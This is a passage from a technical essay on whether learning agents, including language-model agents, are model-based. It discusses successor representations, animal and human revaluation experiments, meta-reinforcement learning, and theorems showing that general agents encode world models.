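A forecast of 0.8 earns $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ if the agent succeeds and loses 0.64 if it fails. A forecast of 0.2 before a failure loses 0.04. For a given chance of success, the expected reward is highest when the forecast $q$ equals that chance. In tests on search and mathematical reasoning with a model of about two billion parameters, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over other training methods.

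This agent has no reversible access in the survey's sense. It makes its forecast before acting and for only one plan, so the harness cannot submit three commands and compare the results. But an engineer can point to the text that contains the prediction, the trainer scores that text against what happened, and the next action is conditioned on it. This makes the agent model-based under the explicit-model definition, though less clearly so than WebDreamer. The disk-space agent has no such training for its remark about the build. It might write such a remark in one run and omit it in the next, and the trainer rewards the remark only along with the rest of the attempt. The format-capability gap is another reason not to treat a sentence as a prediction from a transition model just because it is about the future.

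A language model can also use an explicit model to write a policy as a program. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra) the source code of simulated environments, including grid worlds and multi-agent combat tasks. The agent read how actions change the state, wrote a control program, and in many cases revised it after watching it run. The finished program then acted without further calls to the language model. The researchers report that such programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience of the environment.

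In the textbook's terms this is planning, since a computation takes a model (the source code) and produces a policy (the program). As in Dyna, the model shapes the policy but plays no part in its later decisions. The program may be a list of simple rules that don't predict the next state. Whether the agent is model-based therefore depends on whether "the agent" means the program that acts or the larger process that wrote it.

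### The known transition function of text

At the token level, a language-model agent always has a perfect transition function available. If a known model is enough to make AlphaZero model-based, every language-model agent may seem to be model-based automatically.

But an agent is model-based only if it uses the transition function as a model. When a language model generates text in the ordinary way, it takes an action each time it adds a token. It doesn't first try several tokens, see where each leads and choose among them. Similarly, the robot walking up the stairs is subject to the building's transition function but doesn't use a model of it. Ordinary generation is therefore model-free at the token level too.

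Some harnesses do explore alternatives. They generate several continuations of the text so far, score them and carry on from the best. This is planning with a known model, and together with a learned policy it puts the system in the same category as AlphaZero. Such a search covers most of what matters in a mathematics problem, where the work consists of writing a correct argument, but very little of what matters for the disk-space agent. It can determine exactly how the text would read if the next token were "delete", but not what the server would do. The agent would be model-based at the token level and remain model-free at the environment level, unless some of its generated text served as a simulation of the server.

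Even with a perfect transition model of the whole task, a search needs a good way to score what it finds. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which expands all actions evenly and ignores the policy prior, performance collapsed even though the search used the true environment as its model. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five steps of search were enough to try every action, but picking the one with the highest estimated value did substantially worse than following the policy. The value function was apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took. A search over tokens also has exact transitions and depends on its scoring in the same way.

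A copy of the server would be the environment-level equivalent of this ready-made, perfect model. If a training system saved the server after the agent's third command, then tried several fourth commands, restoring the saved copy each time, it would have reversible access to the real dynamics. If it used the results to choose commands or improve the policy, its training would be model-based, with the copy as the model. Ordinary GRPO restarts each attempt from the beginning of the task, as any method that learns from repeated episodes does, so the disk-space agent's training remains model-free.

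## Predictive representations and responses to changed outcomes

Under the predictive definition, an agent is model-based if it has learned information, in any form, that predicts the consequences of its actions. The information does not have to be in an identifiable component. Read literally, this definition includes almost every agent. The delivery robot's value of 8 for the lift is a prediction, since reward is one of the consequences of taking the lift. If such a prediction were enough, plain Q-learning would produce model-based agents.

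Agents differ in how much their stored information predicts. A stored action value predicts only total reward. A successor representation predicts which states the agent will visit if it keeps its current policy. A transition model predicts the next state after any action, including actions that the policy never takes. Agents with these different kinds of knowledge can behave identically until rewards or transitions change, and then their behavior differs.

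### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. Two states with similar futures then get similar descriptions, and what an agent learns about the value of one carries over to the other. The description takes the form of a table $M$ with a row and a column for every state. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$ and follows its present policy $\pi$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$:

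$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and for 0 otherwise.

Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, so that $P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. The probabilities for two steps are the entries of $P_\pi^2$, those for three steps are the entries of $P_\pi^3$, and so on. Adding up the discounted visits gives

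$$M = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1},$$

where the last step is the matrix version of $1 + x + x^2 + \dots = 1/(1-x)$. If the vector $r$ lists the expected reward in each state, the values of all the states are

$$V = M r.$$

*Reward Bases* derives this formula by expanding the value function as $r + \gamma P_\pi r + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 r + \dots$ and factoring out $r$. An agent that has stored $M$ can therefore recompute every value as soon as $r$ changes.

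The agent doesn't need to know $P_\pi$ to learn $M$. Each time it moves from $s$ to $s'$, it can adjust the whole row for $s$:

$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\big[\,\mathbb{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}_s$ is a row with a 1 in the column for $s$ and zeros elsewhere. This is the same kind of update as the Q-learning formula in Dyna-Q, with visits to states in place of reward. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that an agent can learn $M$ in this model-free manner and still relearn its values quickly after a change of reward, much as a model-based learner does. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* suggests that this could explain some flexible choices in animals and people that look model-based.

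### Swapped rewards and swapped transitions

Suppose an agent starts in room S, which has one door to room A and one to room B. A leads to C, where the reward is 10, and B leads to D, where the reward is 1. The episode ends in C or D, so no discounting is necessary and $\gamma = 1$. The agent has tried both doors and now always chooses A. To compare the doors it needs a successor row for each of them:

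| First choice | S | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door to A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying these rows by the rewards gives 10 for the door to A and 1 for the door to B. An agent with stored action values has the same two numbers in its table. An agent with a transition model computes them by following the paths from S to A to C and from S to B to D.

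The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that C gives 1 and D gives 10. The experimenter puts the agent directly into A or B several times, lets it walk on and collect the new reward, and then returns it to S for a single choice. The agent with stored action values has updated its values for rooms A and B, but it has not used either door in S since the change, so its values for the doors are still 10 and 1. It goes to A and earns 1. The agent with the successor representation multiplies its old rows by the new rewards, gets 1 and 10, and correctly goes to B. The agent with the transition model also goes to B.

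In the next case, the rewards return to their original values and the connections are swapped, so that A leads to D and B leads to C. The agent again experiences the change only from A and B. The transition model now contains the new connections, and following them gives 1 for the door to A and 10 for the door to B. The successor representation has new rows for rooms A and B, but its row for the door to A still predicts C, and its row for the door to B still predicts D. Multiplying these rows by the rewards gives 10 and 1, so the agent wrongly chooses the door to A.

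| Stored knowledge | Values of A and B after the reward swap | Values of A and B after the transition swap |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Transition model | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

The agent with the successor representation fails because it uses only the rows for the two doors. If it also knew that the first door leads into A, it could look up the new row for A and choose correctly, but that would be one-step planning with a transition model.

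For the present policy, the successor representation mathematically contains the transitions. Solving the formula for $P_\pi$ gives $P_\pi = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$, so an engineer with the complete and correct matrix could recover the one-step probabilities. But an agent that only computes $Mr$ never does this inversion, and the inversion would fail after the transition swap. With a stale row for S and new rows for A and B, it returns a "probability" of $-1$ for going from S straight to D, which means the table no longer describes any possible building.

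Under the explicit-model definition, such an agent is model-free when it chooses an action, because its table does not give the next state for a given action. Under the predictive definition, it is model-based to a limited extent, because it has learned where its current policy leads. I would describe it as predicting long-run visits under its current policy, which is more informative than either label.

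### Devaluation in animals and revaluation in people

The test with the rooms comes from psychology. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes its classic form, *outcome devaluation*. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness in a different setting. Finally, the animal can press the levers again, but neither delivers anything. If the animal now prefers the lever for the other flavour, its choice must draw on some memory of which pellet each lever produced.

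The levers deliver no pellets during the test, because otherwise the animal could learn from the first unpleasant one. The test uses more than one lever because, with only one, a drop in pressing might reflect a general loss of appetite. Animals usually pass this test at first, but after extensive training under some conditions they may keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the inflexible behaviour habitual, and many researchers have equated the two with model-based and model-free reinforcement learning.

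An agent passes the *changed-outcome test*, a behavioural criterion, if its choice changes at once when outcomes or transitions change, without retraining on the old choice. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers have traditionally taken success after either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning. The room example shows that success after a change of reward is not enough to identify model-based learning, because a successor representation can also handle such changes.

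Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people for this difference in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games. Each game began with two sequences of three pictures that led to different rewards. The players then saw sequences that started from the second picture. In eight games the rewards had swapped places, in eight the final pictures had swapped places (a change in transitions), and in four nothing had changed. At the end of each game, the players rated the two opening pictures, which they had not seen since the original sequences.

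The players adjusted their preferences after both kinds of change, but they adjusted more after a reward swap and took longer to answer after a transition swap. A purely model-free learner would not have adjusted after either swap, and a purely model-based learner would have adjusted equally after both. A mixture of the two would have adjusted less than the model-based learner, but still equally after both swaps. A learner using only a successor representation would have adjusted after a reward swap but not after a transition swap. A successor representation combined with some model-based calculation fitted the ratings.

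The second experiment, with 88 people who moved through the rooms of a castle, included a condition designed to rule out the possibility that people are just slower to learn new connections than new rewards. In the earlier example, suppose that room B has a second exit to room E, which the agent has learned to ignore because E gives no reward. Then E starts to give 20. Only a reward has changed, but this changes the best action in B. A planner in S would now value the door to B at 20, while the successor row for that door still predicts ending in D, so it gives a value of 1.

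The odds that a participant switched were about 2.2 times as high after a plain reward swap as after a transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as after a change like the one in room E. The last two conditions did not differ reliably. Slow learning of transitions doesn't explain why people did badly in the room E condition, where no transition had changed. However, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which uses the same kind of test, still includes this explanation among its alternatives, simulating a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

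### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment gives one crucial observation per animal, after long training. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that gives a new observation on nearly every trial. The player first chooses between two options, X and Y. X leads to state x on 70% of trials and to state y on the other 30%, and Y does the reverse. In each state, the player chooses between two further options, each of which pays money with a probability that drifts slowly over the experiment.

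The informative trials are those in which a rare transition comes before a reward. Say both second-stage states are worth 0.5 to the player, who chooses X, lands unexpectedly in y and wins, so that the estimated value of y rises to 0.7. A model-based learner computes

$$Q(X) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56, \qquad Q(Y) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64,$$

and tends to choose Y next, since Y is the better way to reach y. A simple model-free learner raises the value of X, because it chose X and won, and tends to choose X again. After a common transition, both learners tend to repeat a rewarded choice. A model-based learner should therefore show an interaction: the effect of a reward on the next choice should depend on whether the transition was common or rare.

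Seventeen people each did 201 trials. As a group, they were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to a reward, whatever the transition, and they also showed the interaction between reward and transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% for the model-based values and 61% for the model-free ones. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value. Daw and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner.

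### A bandit whose arms swap

A network can learn to produce the interaction through a training algorithm that has no transition model, so the interaction alone may not show that the player works out where X and Y lead. The reason is easier to see in a simpler problem, a *two-armed bandit*, which is a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays out on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and after each pull there is a 5% chance that they swap payout rates.

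Suppose a developer applies policy-gradient training to a network that receives no input. The network can learn only a fixed probability of pulling each arm. If training stops during a long period in which the left arm is better, the network will keep pulling left after the arms swap. Further training could slowly reverse the preference, but the next swap would make the new preference wrong.

Now give the network a record of its recent pulls and payouts, and train it over many episodes that contain swaps. Policies that respond well to a run of failures earn more, so training favours them. We can calculate the best response. Let $b$ be the probability, given the record so far, that the left arm is currently the better one. After a pull of the left arm that pays nothing, Bayes' rule and the chance of a swap give

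$$\tilde b = \frac{0.2\,b}{0.2\,b + 0.8\,(1-b)}, \qquad b' = 0.95\,\tilde b + 0.05\,(1-\tilde b).$$

After a long run of payouts on the left, $b$ settles at about 0.93. One failure lowers it to 0.75 and a second to 0.44, which makes the right arm the better choice. A network that has learned this rule changes arms after two failures in a row, even though its weights are frozen and it has not tried the right arm since the swap. People also use this example in the dispute over whether trained agents pursue reward.

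Whether this network passes the changed-outcome test depends on what "retraining" means. The developer has not retrained it, because no weight has changed. But the network needed two failures with the old choice before it switched, whereas the animal in the devaluation experiment got no such feedback from the lever. We could remove this difference by adding a lamp that lights on the side of the better arm. A network trained with the lamp would switch without failing first. It would do better on the test than the network without the lamp, even though following a lamp requires much less knowledge of the machine than tracking $b$.

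Wang et al. (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained networks of this kind. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they carried activity forward from one step to the next, and their input included the previous action and reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted the weights over a long series of bandit problems. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the networks new problems. The networks tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms written for bandits. When trained on bandits whose two payout probabilities always summed to 1, they found the better arm faster, because evidence about one arm was also evidence about the other.

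This effect is called *meta-reinforcement learning*. One learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, and the trained network's activity implements a second learning algorithm. The two algorithms can differ greatly. In a bandit task that alternated between stable and volatile periods, the network, with its weights frozen, adapted faster during the volatile periods, as people do. Its learning rates, estimated from its choices, were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the training algorithm used to adjust the weights.

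Wang and colleagues also tested such a network on the two-step task. With its weights frozen, the network showed the same interaction between reward and transition as a model-based learner. So knowing how the training algorithm is classified is not enough to predict how the trained network will respond to a changed outcome. The behaviour alone does not show that the network had learned to plan.

### Habits that imitate planning

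Akam and colleagues simulated agents that produce the interaction without working out where either option leads. They used a simplified two-step task with 80/20 transitions and a single action in each second-stage state. One second-stage state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped between blocks of trials. The task is similar to the swapping bandit with an extra step at the start.

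Their *reward-as-cue* agent treats the result of the last trial as a signal for the next choice. It learns four fixed responses by model-free methods. It chooses X after a reward in x or no reward in y, and Y after a reward in y or no reward in x. If the agent chooses X, lands in y by a rare transition and is rewarded, it switches to Y, just as a planner would. The agent learns these responses because they earn more over many trials, and no part of it represents that Y usually leads to y.

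Researchers can identify this agent from a longer record of trials, because only the most recent trial affects its choices, whereas in a model-based learner the influence of earlier trials fades gradually. The *latent-state* agent is harder to distinguish. It tracks the probability that x is currently the richer state, using Bayes' rule as in the bandit, and chooses X when x is probably richer and Y when y is. Over many trials, its choices look very similar to those of a model-based learner, and it earns about as much. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by comparing how well each kind of agent fit simulated choices, but the candidates they compared already included the agents that had generated those choices.

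The latent-state agent has learned how often each state gives reward and how often the states swap reward rates, which I would count as predictive information. But it does not calculate where X and Y lead. It chooses X as a fixed response to estimating that x gives reward more often, so its behavior resembles planning only as long as X still leads mostly to x.

Even an ordinary model-free learner can show the interaction in the simplified task. On trials when it chooses correctly, its preference for the chosen option tends to be stronger before the trial begins. Correct choices also lead more often to a reward after a common transition, so the analysis mistakenly attributes the earlier preference to the events of the trial. Adding a term for whether the choice was correct removes this error, but it does not expose the reward-as-cue and latent-state agents, whose choices do depend on the combination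 of state and reward.

Planning also brings little benefit in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the best model-based one on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain from planning in its simulations of the task. In the simplified version, the best model-free learner won on 59.4% of trials and the best model-based one on 64.9%, but the latent-state strategy did about as well as planning. Training a network on reward alone does not favor planning over a habit that earns the same reward.

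In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and a co-author (2022) trained recurrent networks on a two-stage task and fitted several families of strategy to the networks' choice probabilities. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state predictions were consistent with the probabilities trial by trial. The networks' internal activity also moved closer to a latent-state pattern with more training. This is a conference abstract about one task, so I wouldn't generalize from it to all recurrent networks. But the result weakens the inference that a network must be planning if it behaves like a model-based learner in the two-stage task.

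A better test changes the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, the fixed rule "if x is richer, choose X" no longer works, but a learner that updates its transition model can still choose well. However, a network trained on thousands of episodes with such reversals could presumably learn to track the current transitions as a second hidden condition, with a fixed response to each combination of the two conditions. A test therefore separates planning from trained responses only if training has not covered the change.

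### When the build cache becomes worthless

The disk-space agent compressed the old logs because, according to its reasoning text, deleting the build cache would make the next build take an hour. Suppose the developer runs the same task again with one added sentence saying that the project has ended, nobody will build the software again, and the cache is now worthless. If the agent then deletes the cache and leaves the logs alone, it has responded at once to the changed outcome, although its weights are the same and it has never deleted this cache and observed the result. For this change, it therefore passes the changed-outcome test and counts as behaviourally model-based.

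This rules out a policy that stores one value for "delete the cache" and ignores the instructions, but it rules out little else. The instructions are part of the policy's input, just as the lamp is for the bandit network. The agent's pretraining text contains many descriptions of people deleting things they no longer need, and its reinforcement learning may have included tasks where the instructions marked a file as disposable. The agent could have learned from these to delete whatever the prompt calls worthless, which would produce the same command as predicting what the server would be like without the cache. Something like a successor representation would also produce that command, because the agent would have learned roughly what deletion leads to and would combine that with the new statement about value.

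When the experimenter spoiled one flavour of pellet, the animal learned nothing new about the levers. It had to remember which lever produced that pellet, so its success is informative. Success is less informative for the language-model agent because the prompt supplies most of the connection between the command and the cache. The sentence about the cache names the object that the command would delete.

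In a closer equivalent, the instructions might mention only that an administrator replaced the compiler last night and that files from the old compiler no longer work. The next build will then take an hour with or without the cache, so deleting the cache won't make the build slower. To use this information, the agent has to connect the compiler to the cache and the cache to the build time. Deleting the cache in this case would be better evidence that the agent has learned something about how builds work. It still wouldn't prove that the agent calculated the consequences when it made the choice, because manuals and forum posts also advise people to clear the cache after changing a compiler.

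Failure would also be ambiguous, because an agent that leaves the worthless cache alone may lack the relevant knowledge or may have learned to avoid deleting anything it cannot restore. Testing more varied changes would narrow the possibilities, particularly if they altered what commands do as well as what the results are worth. There is a theorem that a policy able to meet a wide enough range of goals must encode the transitions, but one correct response to one prompt falls far short of demonstrating that range. The disk-space agent very probably has some predictive information about builds and disks, but its success in responding to the prompt does not show whether it compared the consequences of the two commands before choosing.

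## When a policy must contain a model of its environment

A trained habit can explain one correct response to a changed outcome more easily than success at a very large number of different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent achieves enough multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. This holds for any architecture and training method. Such an agent has an *implicit world model*, meaning that its policy or activations contain information about the transition function, but no separate module holds it.

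### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the complete state. It must also be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The delivery robot's building meets this condition if a mechanic always frees a jammed lift, so that the robot can go back to the lobby and try again. In this example, the lift has aged and now reaches the office only seven times in ten.

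The agent receives a goal together with the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals ask for a particular state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of such sub-goals has a *depth*, which is the number of sub-goals in it, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The theorem requires a minimum of competence. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy

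$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi').$$

The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to achieve it at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's rationality or how it reaches its decisions.

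### The point where the agent switches goals

Suppose we want to know how reliable the lift is and can only ask the robot what it would do. We offer it a goal with two options. Both require it to take the lift ten times, returning to the lobby after each ride. The first option succeeds if at most $r$ of the rides reach the office, and the second if more than $r$ do. Each option starts with a different move, say a left turn for the first and a right turn for the second, so the robot's first move shows which it has chosen.

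With a lift that works 70% of the time, the chances are as follows.

| $r$ | At most $r$ arrivals (turn left) | More than $r$ arrivals (turn right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot turns right for every $r$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. It switches at the median number of arrivals, which is $0.7 \times 11 = 7.7$ rounded down to 7. Dividing 7 by the ten rides gives an estimate of 0.7 for the lift's reliability. If the lift worked 80% of the time, the robot would switch at 8. We can therefore estimate the lift's reliability from the robot's first moves without riding the lift, and the same procedure works for any state, action and next state.

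The switch point is less certain when the robot is imperfect. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This holds at $r = 6$ and $r = 7$ but not at $r = 5$ or $r = 8$, so the robot can switch anywhere from $r = 6$ to $r = 8$, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How accurate the recovered model is

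Write $P$ for a true transition probability and $\hat P$ for the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the numerator is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. At depth $n = 50$, the denominator is $49 \times 0.9 = 44.1$ and the bound is about 0.10. Quadrupling the depth to $n = 200$ halves the bound to about 0.05, just as quadrupling a sample size halves the standard error.

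Even for an agent with a high failure rate, the guaranteed error can be small if the goals are deep enough. For this lift, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires goals of depth about 190 if the agent has $\delta = 0.1$. The required depth is about 1,700 for an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which achieves only a tenth of what is possible.

The bound is less informative for rare events. If the lift's cable snaps on one ride in a hundred, the bound at $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The theorem is then compatible with a highly competent agent that has learned nothing about snapping cables. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need only learn the more common transitions.

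They also prove that no procedure can extract an informative bound on the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal *myopic* agent, one whose goals must come true immediately after its first action. Such an agent may need to know which action is most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to know how likely. For example, if the robot has to be in the office at the next step, it should take the lift, because the stairs lead to the landing first. The lift is the right choice whether it works 1% or 99% of the time, so the robot's choice doesn't reveal how reliable the lift is.

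Richens and colleagues summarize the main theorem as showing there is no model-free path to general agents. The claim concerns the finished agent, so a developer can still use model-free training. If the resulting agent is competent at enough deep goals, its policy will encode the environment's transitions.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

The theorem requires a success bound on every goal, but real agents often do well on most goals and fail completely at a few. Richens and colleagues tested whether recovery still works for such agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to only a few states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. They then used a simplified version of the recovery algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from each agent's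 choices.

At every length of record and every goal depth, the agent failed some goals completely. The worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, which makes the denominator of the bound zero, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The algorithm still recovered the transition function with a low average error. As the agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4%, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. Average competence seems to be enough in an environment this small, with 100 state-action pairs, but that may not hold for a server with trillions of bits of state.

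### Agents that act at random or cannot see the state

The original theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees its whole environment. A language-model agent samples its tokens from a probability distribution and sees only part of its environment, so the theorem does not cover it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

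For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about the lift. Below that limit, the agent must favour the better option whenever the gap is wide enough, and the switching point is visible in its probabilities. With $n$ rides, the new bound is

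$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

Cifuentes counts the depth of a goal with $n$ rides as $2n+1$. For $P = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 rides, $L$ is about 0.81 and the bound is about 0.11. The original theorem gives a bound of about 0.07 at the same depth of 101, so randomness loosens the bound somewhat.

The theorem extends to partial observability, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require hardly any skill at navigation. There is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually take the lift from the lobby the required number of times. Its only real decision is the first move, where it has to know which option is more likely. It can also achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals refer to the real state.

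The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent whose observations never change can meet every achievable goal of that kind while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes also expects that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. An automatic check on free disk space refers to the real state of the server, so a language-model agent can reasonably be given goals about the environment's state. But such an agent has a limited number of steps, so it cannot act at random until the task happens to be completed.

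Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can choose between two goals, reaching the office $k$ times in a row or having the lift jam on its first ride. With $P = 0.7$, the probability of three arrivals in a row is 0.343 and the probability of a jam is 0.3, so an optimal robot aims for the arrivals. For four arrivals the probability falls to 0.240, so the robot aims for the jam. These two choices alone imply $P^3 \ge 1-P \ge P^4$, which places $P$ between about 0.68 and 0.72. For optimal deterministic agents, the error of the full method shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

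### From a recoverable model to a model-based agent

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently general agent encodes a model, but they state that they do not prove "its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Their result therefore does not establish that such an agent is model-based in the ordinary sense, which means that it predicts consequences when it chooses.

The either-or goals show why the gap matters. An engineer who knows that the lift works 70% of the time could write the correct answers for $r = 0$ to $10$ on a card, as seven right turns followed by four left turns. A robot that reads its move from the card passes the test perfectly. The algorithm recovers 0.7 by finding where the right turns stop, but the robot never computes a probability or a next state. The engineer did the predicting, and for a trained agent, training could have had the same effect by rewarding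 the correct turns one at a time.

One objection is that no card could cover every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth $n$, as $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A network that handled them all would need a compact way to produce the answers, and storing the transition probabilities and calculating from them is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to suspect that very general agents do calculate, but the argument depends on what fits in memory and what training is likely to find, and neither theorem establishes it. The proofs use only a small subset of the goals, which a card could cover.

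The theorem is still stronger than some similar-sounding older results, such as Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem, which shows that an agent with consistent preferences behaves *as if* it were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, so an agent that meets its conditions must have acquired information about the environment.

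Researchers use "world model" for at least four different findings, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

| Finding | What would show it | Disk-space example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable information | An outsider can calculate transition probabilities from the agent's choices | Its choices across many tasks imply how much space compression saves |
| Representation of the present state | A simple decoder reads the state from the network's activations | The activations encode that the disk is 97% full |
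| Prediction of the next state | Given a state and a command, the network outputs what follows | It correctly forecasts the free space after compression |
| Prediction that the agent uses | Changing the prediction changes the choice | It would have deleted the cache if it had forecast a quick build |

Researchers trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game, and found that they could decode the positions of the pieces from the activations. These networks represent the current state, but Richens and colleagues distinguish this from predicting how a move will change the board, and reserve "world model" for a predictor of transitions. The predictive definition requires at least that information about the consequences of actions be recoverable from the agent. A prediction of the next state is much clearer evidence of this than a representation of the current one. Evidence that an agent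 uses its predictions is relevant to the planning definition.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes in the environment. The agent's goals vary but the building stays the same, whereas the earlier swapped-transition tests changed where the doors led. An agent can encode the old building perfectly and still be slow to notice that a door has moved. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that agents able to adapt to enough changes in the environment must learn a causal model. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

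### What next-token training supplies

Language models have a more direct source of predictive information than success at many goals. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, considers a text that records an interaction: a task $g$, then an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, $a_t$ the next action and $o_{t+1}$ the observation that follows it. By the rules of probability,

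$$p(a_t, o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g).$$

A network that learns to predict every token of such a text has to learn both factors. Predicting the action tokens trains a policy, and predicting the tokens of the next observation trains a model of what the action does. In a recorded terminal session, for example, the network must predict both the command that lists the largest directories and the list it prints. The same weights make both predictions, so nobody has to build a separate simulator.

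Policy-gradient training on task success supplies only the first kind of signal, because the probabilities of the server's replies drop out of the gradient. During this stage, the agent can get better at predicting the server only as a side effect of learning to choose better commands.

Zhu cautions that predicting plausible sequences does not imply an accurate model of what actions do, particularly for unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. For example, terminal sessions on the internet come from people who mostly knew what they were doing and seldom tested destructive commands on live servers. A network can become very good at continuing typical sessions while remaining poor at predicting the results of commands that competent users avoid, even though an agent needs those predictions to compare good and bad courses of action.

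### Training agents to predict the next state

Some developers now add this kind of experience deliberately. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from expert demonstrations. At each state in a demonstration, the untrained agent proposed several alternative actions, and the researchers executed each one and recorded the resulting state. If the agent entered an invalid date on a travel site, for instance, the record contained the error message. They trained the policy network to predict these states, and then to imitate the expert.

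Compared with imitation alone, success rates rose by 0.9 to 18.4 percentage points across all eight benchmarks for all three models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gain was on a simulated shopping site, where a 3-billion-parameter model went from 41.8% to 60.2%. The agent made no explicit forecasts when it acted, so the benefit must have come from changes in the weights.

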